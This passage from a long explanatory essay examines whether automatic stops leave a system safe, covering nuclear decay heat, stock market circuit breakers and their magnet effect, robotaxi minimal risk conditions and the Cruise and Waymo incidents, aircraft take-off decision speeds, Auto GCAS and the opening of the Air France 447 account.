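The roof tank lasts for 72 hours, after which somebody has to refill it. By the formula above, a reactor of the AP1000's size (3,400 megawatts thermal) still produces about 12 megawatts of heat at that point. Three days is enough for a safe state if help can reach the plant in that time, despite the disaster that caused the shutdown.

A smaller reactor can do without the water as well. At the Shidao Bay plant in China, the fuel is ceramic-coated particles inside graphite balls, which withstand very high temperatures, and the core is narrow enough for heat to escape through its walls. In 2023, engineers cut power to the cooling systems of two reactors there, each running at 200 megawatts, and both cooled down naturally. The drawback of the small size is that each reactor produces less than a tenth of the heat of an AP1000.

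### How a trading halt works

The United States has two kinds of automatic trading halt. One of them, the market-wide circuit breaker, depends on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. A computer compares the index with the previous day's close every second, according to the 2021 *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*, written by US exchanges with advice from trading firms.

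| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The second mechanism, "limit up–limit down", applies to individual securities. Exchanges block trades outside a price band around the security's average price over the previous five minutes. For securities priced above $3, the band is normally 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for most others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for at least five minutes.

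US regulators have changed the market-wide thresholds several times, because each setting led to a different mistake. The first circuit breaker, adopted after the October 1987 crash, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by a fixed number of points. On 27 October 1997, a fall of only 4.5 per cent stopped trading for half an hour. After the market reopened, prices fell so fast that a second halt closed it for the day 24 minutes later. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, noted that falls of that size had occurred on 11 days since 1945 and saw little evidence that the market had needed a halt.

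The exchanges then raised the lowest threshold to 10 per cent. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes without setting off the breaker. The current thresholds are a compromise between the 10 per cent threshold and the lower one it replaced.

### Two halts that made matters worse

Stopping one part of a market can disturb the parts that stay open. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) are baskets of shares that investors can trade like a single share. Professional traders keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can do this only if they know what those shares are worth and can trade them.

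US shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards against a sell-off kept nearly half of the shares held by ETFs from trading at the New York Stock Exchange open. The prices of many funds collapsed, which set off 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three halts each. In Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*, the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, says that some exchange-traded products appeared to trade far below the value of their assets.

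The safeguards were probably not the only cause. The price of a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on schedule, and 80 per cent of exchange-traded products never halted. The S&P 500 did not fall far enough to trigger a market-wide halt, so any trouble that halts caused came from stopping parts of the market separately.

China tried the opposite approach in January 2016, with a breaker that stopped all trading at once. It was in use for four trading days. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved by 5 per cent, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7 per cent, trading ended for the day.

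On 4 January, the circuit breaker's first day, the index reached the 5 per cent limit at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed for the day at 1:33, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*. On 7 January, the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the open. Prices reached the 7 per cent limit one minute after trading resumed, according to the German broadcaster DW. By then, Shanghai shares had lost 12 per cent since the end of December and Shenzhen shares 15 per cent, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016).

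The regulator suspended the breaker that night, and the Shanghai index rose by almost 2 per cent the next day. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a spokesman denies that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but admits that it did more harm than good. Analysts told Fortune that the two limits were too low and too close together. After a first halt at 5 per cent, a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop shareholders from selling until the next morning, so anyone who might need to sell had a strong reason to sell immediately.

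Wang, Kim and colleagues' later study, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (2025), also concludes that the breaker was a failure. It looks beyond the main market to spillovers between China's A-shares and B-shares, two separately traded classes of stock.

### How the prospect of a halt can move prices

Unlike a reactor, which behaves the same with or without a scram system, investors may well behave differently because they expect a halt. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, argued that traders who fear a halt will bring their trades forward, which can make prices swing more. Economists call the resulting pull towards the halt threshold the "magnet effect".

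Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing built the best-known model of this effect. The mechanism is already in an early draft by the first three, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2017). The model has a single stock, which pays out at the end of the day, and two investors who disagree about how much it will pay. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares. As long as they can trade, the price *S* is an average of what the stock would be worth if everyone were an optimist (*S<sub>O</sub>*) or a pessimist (*S<sub>P</sub>*), weighted by their shares of total wealth, *w<sub>O</sub>* and *w<sub>P</sub>*:

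$$S = \left(\frac{w_O}{S_O} + \frac{w_P}{S_P}\right)^{-1}$$

When the price falls to a set threshold, trading stops until the end of the day. Neither investor will accept any risk of losing everything, and an investor with borrowed money could now lose everything without being able to sell. The optimist must therefore repay the loan before the market closes, and the pessimist must be willing to hold only shares. For that to happen, the price has to drop to the pessimist's valuation:

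$$S_{\text{halt}} = \min(S_O, S_P)$$

Suppose the optimist values a share at $100 and owns 90 per cent of the wealth, while the pessimist values it at $98. The share ordinarily trades at about $99.80, but at the halt its price is $98. The closure alone causes this 1.8 per cent drop. Because both investors expect it, the optimist starts selling earlier and the price begins to fall before it reaches the threshold.

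Chen and colleagues calculated the size of the effect for a stock with normal daily volatility of 3 per cent and a breaker set at 5 per cent. If the price approaches the threshold a quarter of the way through the day, volatility rises to 6 per cent, about twice what it would be without a breaker. If the price approaches it three quarters of the way through, volatility reaches 4.5 per cent, because the closure would be shorter. The breaker makes daily price swings above 6.5 per cent less likely, but swings between 4.5 and 6.5 per cent more likely.

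Regulators who set a circuit breaker's threshold by looking at how often prices fell that far in years without a breaker will therefore underestimate how often it will stop the market, because the breaker itself makes such falls more likely.

The model has no panics, faulty computers or badly informed investors, so a halt has little chance to do good in it. A halt in the model also closes the market for the rest of the day, whereas most US halts last 15 minutes. In a version where prices moved in a large number of small steps instead of continuously, optimists could keep some of their loans during a halt. The main result still held in that version when optimists owned 30 or 60 per cent of the wealth, but when they owned 90 per cent, the breaker raised prices and reduced volatility instead.

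The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), gives a more balanced account of the benefits. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall. It harms people who trade to share risk and helps when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

### Evidence for and against the pull

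The same researchers looked for the effect in real prices. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how they used trades of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold. (A futures contract commits its holder to buy or sell at a set price on a later date.) As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading grew heavier, and sharp falls became more likely. The model predicts this pattern, but markets also become more volatile in a crisis when there is no breaker, so the pattern alone cannot show that breakers cause it.

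The best test so far came in March 2020, when the COVID-19 outbreak set off four market-wide halts in ten days. The Working Group's report gives these times and prices.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

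The exchanges halted trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The volatility of price quotes then settled at about its usual level for those weeks. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. It also concluded that there was no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent, because prices kept falling after each halt and then stopped at levels unrelated to either threshold.

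That argument is weak. The magnet effect concerns what investors do before a halt, so the fall after reopening is little evidence for or against it. On 16 March investors had almost no time to act before the halt, which came one second after the market opened, when most S&P 500 shares had yet to start trading. Also, no one knows how prices would have moved on those days without halts. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunctioning as prices neared the threshold, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

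The World Federation of Exchanges provides better evidence against a pull. Its researchers studied individual trades and quotes around the same four halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just beforehand, and that afterwards selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in the result, but its data cover the right period.

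Recent work does not resolve the disagreement. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Prices moved faster as they neared the limit and traders behaved more alike, which suggests a pull toward the limit. But in most cases trading volume fell and the market became more stable, which does not fit the rush to sell that the model predicts. *Breaking news* (2026) compares price changes in S&P 500 futures with those that observable economic factors would justify. It finds that prices mostly overshoot, and warns that simple circuit-breaker rules can keep prices from reflecting news as it happens.

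Differences between China in 2016 and the United States in 2020 may explain much of this. In China, the thresholds were 2 points apart in an already volatile market, and the second ended trading for the day. In the United States, the first two thresholds were 6 points apart, and neither stopped trading for more than 15 minutes. No US market has come close to the 20 per cent threshold since 2012, so the Working Group drew no conclusion about whether prices are drawn towards the one limit that ends the day's trading.

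### Who is exposed while trading is stopped

A trading halt freezes the last price, but companies can still lose customers and governments can still announce bad news. Investors bear the effects but cannot trade in response.

Investors who borrow to buy shares face the greatest danger in a trading halt. Suppose an investor owns $100,000 of shares and borrowed $60,000 to buy them. A 7 per cent fall reduces the investor's own stake from $40,000 to $33,000. If trading then halts and the shares reopen another 10 per cent lower, the stake drops to $23,700 before the investor has a chance to sell. The lender may also demand more cash during the halt, which can force the investor to sell something else.

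Such sales spread selling pressure to markets that remain open. In Subrahmanyam's model, traders who expect a halt on the main market move to a smaller one, and prices there become more volatile. In January 2016, investors who could not sell in Shanghai could still sell shares of many mainland companies in Hong Kong, where prices fell 7 per cent in the first week of the year.

Even related markets in the same country may not stop together. In March 2020, the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures halted them by hand after a telephone call, about a minute after each halt in shares. Around 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. The options exchanges cancelled some 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts, leaving some investors without protection they believed they had. On three of the four days with halts, futures had reached their own overnight limit of 5 per cent before the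 stock market opened. The Chicago exchange has since raised that limit to 7 per cent, and it now reopens futures five minutes before shares so that investors have a price to go by. The trading firm Optiver thinks the 2020 halts worked well, but its paper *Market-wide circuit breakers* still asks for coordinated rules outside normal trading hours.

A halt at a known time or price can also attract people who want to exploit it. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) examines markets in which people bet on events with borrowed money. A halt in these markets prevents trading after the cutoff, but it can concentrate trading just before the cutoff and make inside knowledge of the halt's timing more valuable.

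### The case for stopping anyway

Supporters of circuit breakers can argue that halting a market is better than the alternative, even if a halted market is not safe. The Brady Commission, which investigated the 1987 crash, observed that markets had stopped then too, because computers failed and buyers disappeared. It preferred planned, coordinated halts to chaotic ones. On this view, a trading halt is like braking before an unavoidable collision, because it limits the harm even if it does not end in a safe state.

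Halts may also stop a run, in which shareholders sell only because they expect others to sell. A pause gives them time to find out whether there is any other reason to sell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe circuit breakers as the standard tool against such runs, but add that researchers still understand them poorly. A review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found that in most models, stopping trade makes prices less informative and delays volatility, though price limits benefit society in some cases.

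The benefit of a trading halt depends on whether the market has stopped working or is falling in response to bad news, and a price threshold cannot distinguish between the two. Chen recommends looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading and setting wider limits in countries where prices normally move more. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a trigger based on volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

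Any automatic trigger for a trading halt produces false alarms. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates a market with 400 trading agents that run on large language models, and adds a rule outside the models that halts trading after unusual price moves. With agents based on DeepSeek's model, the rule caused 0.6 needless halts per calm hour when the threshold was three standard deviations, and 0.2 when it was five. Agents based on Google's Gemini moved prices more by buying after falls, and the corresponding figures were 2.4 and 1.5. The halts did not trap investors in a falling stock in these simulations. The paper also recommends that an agent that reaches its loss limit stop trading rather than sell its holdings, because many agents selling at once would deepen the fall.

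## Is a stopped car a safe car?

A stopped car is closer to being at rest than a shut-down reactor or a halted market, because it produces no decay heat and has no debts falling due. But other people are still using the road, and a driverless car has nobody on board who can move it out of their way. Whether it is safe depends on where it has stopped, what is near it, and whether its software can determine when to set off again.

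### The minimal risk condition

SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the standard taxonomy of automated driving, J3016. The 2021 edition defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition sets no limit on the risk that remains. An automated system at SAE's level 3 can rely on a person to take over, but at level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

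UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in a lane with a driver on board, specifies a stopping procedure known as a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car begins it if the driver has not responded 10 seconds after a request to take over, or sooner after a severe failure. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, normally by no more than 4 metres per second squared. The original 2020 version allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 and permitted automatic lane changes. The UN's vehicle forum has since drafted a broader regulation that includes driverless vehicles and relies mainly on a safety case, a documented argument by the manufacturer that the vehicle is safe.

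A person can also order the stop remotely. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), California's Department of Motor Vehicles added the minimal risk condition to its rules that year and clarified that a remote operator may bring it about.

### Three places to stop

SAE does not specify where a car should stop. The car may stop in its current path, move out of traffic first, or even return to its depot.

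| Where the car stops | What must still work | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | Traffic from behind, and a blocked lane |
| On the shoulder | Also the sensors to the side and rear, and the ability to change lanes and find a usable shoulder | Fast traffic close by, and people getting out next to it |
| Off the road | Almost everything, possibly for several minutes | Little, if the place is suitable |

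A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in 7.5 seconds, over about 113 metres. If it first has to cross two lanes, at 5 seconds each, it travels another 300 metres and needs working steering and sensors for 17.5 seconds in total. Reaching an exit 2 kilometres away takes more than a minute at 30 metres per second.

The safest place to stop is therefore the hardest to reach, and the car has just lost some of its abilities. Designers can program the car to leave the road if its sensors work and to stop in its lane if they don't. But the car can select the wrong option if it has poor information about its own condition or its surroundings.

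A vehicle may need a safe place to stop even if nothing is broken. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) considers heavy driverless trucks that the police divert around a closed freeway. The diversion may take a truck outside the conditions it was built for, and the truck may then have to move to a minimal risk condition.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. After the crash, the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the two companies' boards, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Their findings, published in January 2024, agree on the main events with the recall report Cruise had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

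A car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her at about 30 kilometres per hour, ran over her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over out of the traffic. The car drove forward about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres per hour, with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

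One of the car's cameras had her legs in view throughout. Exponent found that the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

The argument for automatic stopping has five conditions, and the one that failed here was that the system can reach the safe state. The car could not get to the roadside without dragging someone, but the software had no record of a person in the way, so it misjudged the situation and began to pull over. The car had already stopped by then, which had ended the harm, and pulling over caused more.

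Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash of this kind. A rule to stay put after every collision would be simpler, but it would leave some cars and passengers in traffic, where another vehicle could hit them. The software therefore has to distinguish crashes after which the car should stay put from those after which it should move.

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. It also accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging, which Cruise denied. A California State Assembly document on the industry lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both permits.

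Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has also had trouble with cars ending a stop too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

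One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

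### When many cars stop at once

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected up to 130,000 customers, and Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The cars are programmed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff that it has made the safest choice. So many cars did this at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion.

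A small shortage of staff can cause this. Suppose ten people can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total, but 25 arrive every minute. The queue grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait five minutes. As with the earthquake at Fukushima, the event that caused the stops also made it harder for people to take over.

Some of the robotaxis also blocked each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat every car as independent, according to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. Waymo eventually dealt with the fleet as a whole, telling the cars to pull over and park and then bringing them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It has since begun updating its cars to give them more information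 about regional power cuts.

Traffic jammed after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, and Waymo cars stood still for up to 20 minutes, some of them in junctions full of pedestrians. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the batteries of a number of cars apparently went flat, but gives no count. Waymo's staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach and move the cars.

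An electric robotaxi waiting in traffic keeps using power to run its computers and sensors, so it can wait only as long as its battery lasts. Once the battery is empty, the car cannot move out of anyone's way.

Stopped cars cause the most trouble for fire engines and ambulances. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said in August 2023 that robotaxis had interfered with the department's work 55 times that year. On a narrow street, one stopped car can hold up a fire engine, even if the car's passengers are in no danger.

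A car that stops for a minute at a confusing junction lowers its own risk of a crash and delays a few people. If 100 cars do this in one district, they can keep ambulances out. The harm from a needless stop, *C* in the formula for when stopping is worthwhile, therefore depends on how many other cars are stopping, and a car that decides alone cannot take this into account.

### The freeway ban and the recalls of 2026

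Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. A year later, California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere in the United States. The recall filings describe a problem that is nearly the opposite of cars stopping in dangerous places.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first freeway incidents. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo says the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which it does not name. The new software gives construction zones more weight and makes a car slow down if it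 may be in one. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

The incursions began again in the autumn. Eight Waymo cars were involved in closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. Waymo also changed its software the same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the federal recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, another three cars drove into coned-off lanes.

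The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo filed a recall for the closed-lane problem on 19 November.

The clearest evidence about stopping on fast roads comes from an earlier recall over flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo says the defect could make its cars "slow but not stop" on faster roads.

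| Recall in 2026 | Vehicles | Problem | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026 (May) | 3,791 | On faster roads, cars may not stop for a flooded lane | Avoid such roads when and where floods are likely |
| 26E035 (summer) | 3,871 | Cars drive at speed into freeway construction zones | New software, after a pause in freeway rides |
| 26E086 (November) | 4,488 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving | No freeway rides |

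The cars in these cases were driving where they should have stopped or should never have gone. None of them caused danger by stopping on a freeway. Waymo does not explain why its software preferred slowing to stopping in front of the flood, but a plausible reason is that needless stops also do harm. If a needless stop on a quiet street does a hundredth of the harm of driving into deep water, a car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 1 per cent. On a fast road, where another vehicle may hit the car from behind, a needless stop might do a third as much harm as driving into deep water. The car should then stop only if the chance exceeds 25 per cent. Raising the threshold for this reason will lead to fewer needless stops but more cars driving into deep water.

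Stopping would also have been wrong for the car on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains, from a driver's point of view, the manoeuvre the car met. Police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that traffic behind them slows and a gap opens ahead, where crews can clear debris or a crash. The right response is to stay behind the police at their speed.

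Two of the remedies keep cars off certain roads, and so out of situations where they might have no good option. Neither requires a better way of stopping, but they limit the service, because a robotaxi that stays off freeways is of little use for long trips.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and called them "largely isolated". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also cites the company's claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In June 2026, Waymo reported more than 170 million autonomous miles and claimed a 13-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. A 13-fold reduction is about 92 per cent, which is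 consistent with the 95 per cent figure.

These large differences over so many miles are good evidence that the cars drive safely in ordinary traffic, but weaker evidence that they do so on freeways. Waymo had by then offered freeway rides for only a few months, in five of its 15 metropolitan areas, so most of the miles probably come from slower streets. Crash rates also don't include delays to ambulances blocked by a robotaxi.

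The absence of collisions in closed lanes is only somewhat reassuring, because there were few incidents and other people may have prevented a crash. On Interstate 280, for example, an officer swerved in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down. Fraichard suspected that visitors had similarly prevented collisions with museum robots.

### What regulators require beyond a stop

California's rules now deal with what happens after a car has stopped. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces the requirements, which the state approved in April 2026:

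- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a way of overriding the automated system by hand.
- When emergency officials close off an area, companies must order their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message, and no others may enter.
- Companies must report system failures, hard braking and "vehicle immobilizations".
- The DMV may restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates.

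Each company also needs a plan that tells first responders how to remove a vehicle from the road, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company then has 72 hours to respond.

The duty to leave an emergency area goes further than the minimal risk condition, because a car has to move to satisfy it. A car with a flat battery, or one waiting for a remote worker's answer, cannot comply. But the two-minute deadline applies to the company's order. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency changed its draft to match the state statute, under which a manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. A company can therefore meet the deadline while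 its cars are still stuck in the street.

The reporting rules treat an immobilised car as a sign of trouble, even if it has reached its official end state. Companies used to report each time a test driver switched off the automated system. The DMV dropped this requirement because the reports included routine and precautionary interventions and revealed little about safety.

The DMV suspended Cruise's whole driverless service in 2023, but it can also impose targeted restrictions. Waymo lost only its access to freeways and could keep running on other streets. To regain access, it has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways.

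Texas has tightened its rules for similar reasons. A 2025 state law requires companies to get authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles and to confirm that each vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its automated system fails. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new regulations also require emergency response plans and closer oversight, after robotaxis blocked first responders.

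Under the definition in Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a vehicle in a minimal risk condition must ensure the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic. A car that stops across the entrance to a fire station might meet SAE's definition, but it would be hard to argue that it meets the German one.

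## What can protect an aircraft or a walking robot that cannot simply stop?

A car can stop almost anywhere, even if it then blocks the road. An aircraft can come to rest only on the ground, and late in its take-off run it doesn't have enough runway left to stop. A walking robot may fall over if it loses power. Aircraft and walking robots therefore need protective responses that keep them under control while they move, and they often need to go through more steps before they can come to rest.

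### Take-off decision speed

Before each take-off, an airliner's crew determines a decision speed called V1. If an engine fails below that speed, the pilots brake, but above it they take off with the remaining power because the aircraft would not be able to stop before the end of the runway. At V1, the captain usually takes a hand off the thrust levers to avoid pulling them back by instinct.

The decision speed has to be low enough to leave room for braking and high enough for the aircraft to take off with a failed engine. In an invented example, a twin-engine airliner accelerates at 2 metres per second squared with both engines and 1 with one engine. It brakes at 3 metres per second squared and lifts off at 80 metres per second. The pilots take 2 seconds to react, during which the speed stays constant, and the aircraft needs 300 metres to lift off and climb to 35 feet (11 metres), the height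 it normally has to reach by the end of the runway. If an engine fails at speed *v*, the total distances from the start of the run are

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{4} + 2v + \frac{v^2}{6}, \qquad d_{\text{fly}} = \frac{v^2}{4} + \frac{80^2 - v^2}{2} + 300$$

| Runway length | Highest speed for stopping | Lowest speed for taking off |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 m | 75 m/s | 63 m/s |
| 2,250 m | 71 m/s | 71 m/s |
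| 2,000 m | 67 m/s | 77 m/s |

The crew can choose any decision speed between 63 and 75 metres per second on the 2,500-metre runway, but only 71 metres per second (256 kilometres per hour) works on the 2,250-metre runway. On the shorter runway, a mechanism that always braked after an engine failure would respond correctly during the first 35 seconds of the take-off run but incorrectly during the last four or five.

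The 2,000-metre runway is too short. If an engine fails when the aircraft is moving at between 67 and 77 metres per second, it is going too fast to stop and too slowly to take off on the runway that remains. The aircraft is in this speed range for about five seconds. The crew has to avoid this danger before takeoff, by using a longer runway or carrying less weight.

### How Auto GCAS works

Once an aircraft is flying, an automatic system can protect it only by changing how it flies. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, does this for fighter pilots who have lost consciousness or no longer know which way is up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground causes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The system works in five steps, most of which Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes:

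1. **Prediction.** A computer combines the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored map of the terrain to predict whether it is about to hit the ground.
2. **Waiting.** The system does nothing until the last moment at which its recovery manoeuvre would still work.
3. **Roll.** It rolls the aircraft until the wings are level, so that pulling up will lift the aircraft away from the ground.
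4. **Pull-up.** It raises the nose with a force of 5g, five times the aircraft's weight.
5. **Return of control.** Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot has control again. The pilot can also override the system during the manoeuvre.

The system waits because F-16 pilots often fly low or dive on purpose. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighter units, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. If it interrupted normal flying, pilots would have a reason to switch it off.

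An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 177 metres of height every second. If the roll takes 2 seconds, it uses 350 metres, and the 5g pull-up takes roughly another 470, so the system has to act at about 820 metres above flat ground, plus a safety margin. If it acted at 2,000 metres, it would interrupt dives that a conscious pilot could safely continue for more than six seconds.

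Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to less than 8,000 (2,400 metres) in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student three times by radio to recover, and a cockpit alarm called out "altitude" and later "pull up", but the unconscious pilot could not respond. At about the time of the third radio call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that this was considered the system's fourth confirmed save.

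Automatic ground collision avoidance had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install it on its own F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably from an earlier date, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Although Lockheed Martin and the laboratory both helped to develop the system, the saves are convincing evidence that it works, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of surviving without help. We cannot tell from the saves how often the system intervenes unnecessarily.

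Auto GCAS restores controlled flight, which is safe only while a pilot or a system keeps flying the aircraft. In the Arizona case, the pilot woke up during the recovery and pulled up harder. If a pilot stays unconscious, Auto GCAS can pull the aircraft away from the ground again, but it cannot land it. Controlled flight, like a loiter circle, can last only until the fuel runs out.

### Air France 447: an autopilot that withdrew

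An automatic system may instead respond to a fault by switching itself off and leaving the crew to fly the aircraft. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight-control system responded as designed by rejecting the unreliable speed data, disengaging the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switching to a control mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

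According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, while the captain was resting outside the cockpit. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, became too steep for the wings to produce enough lift, a condition called a stall.

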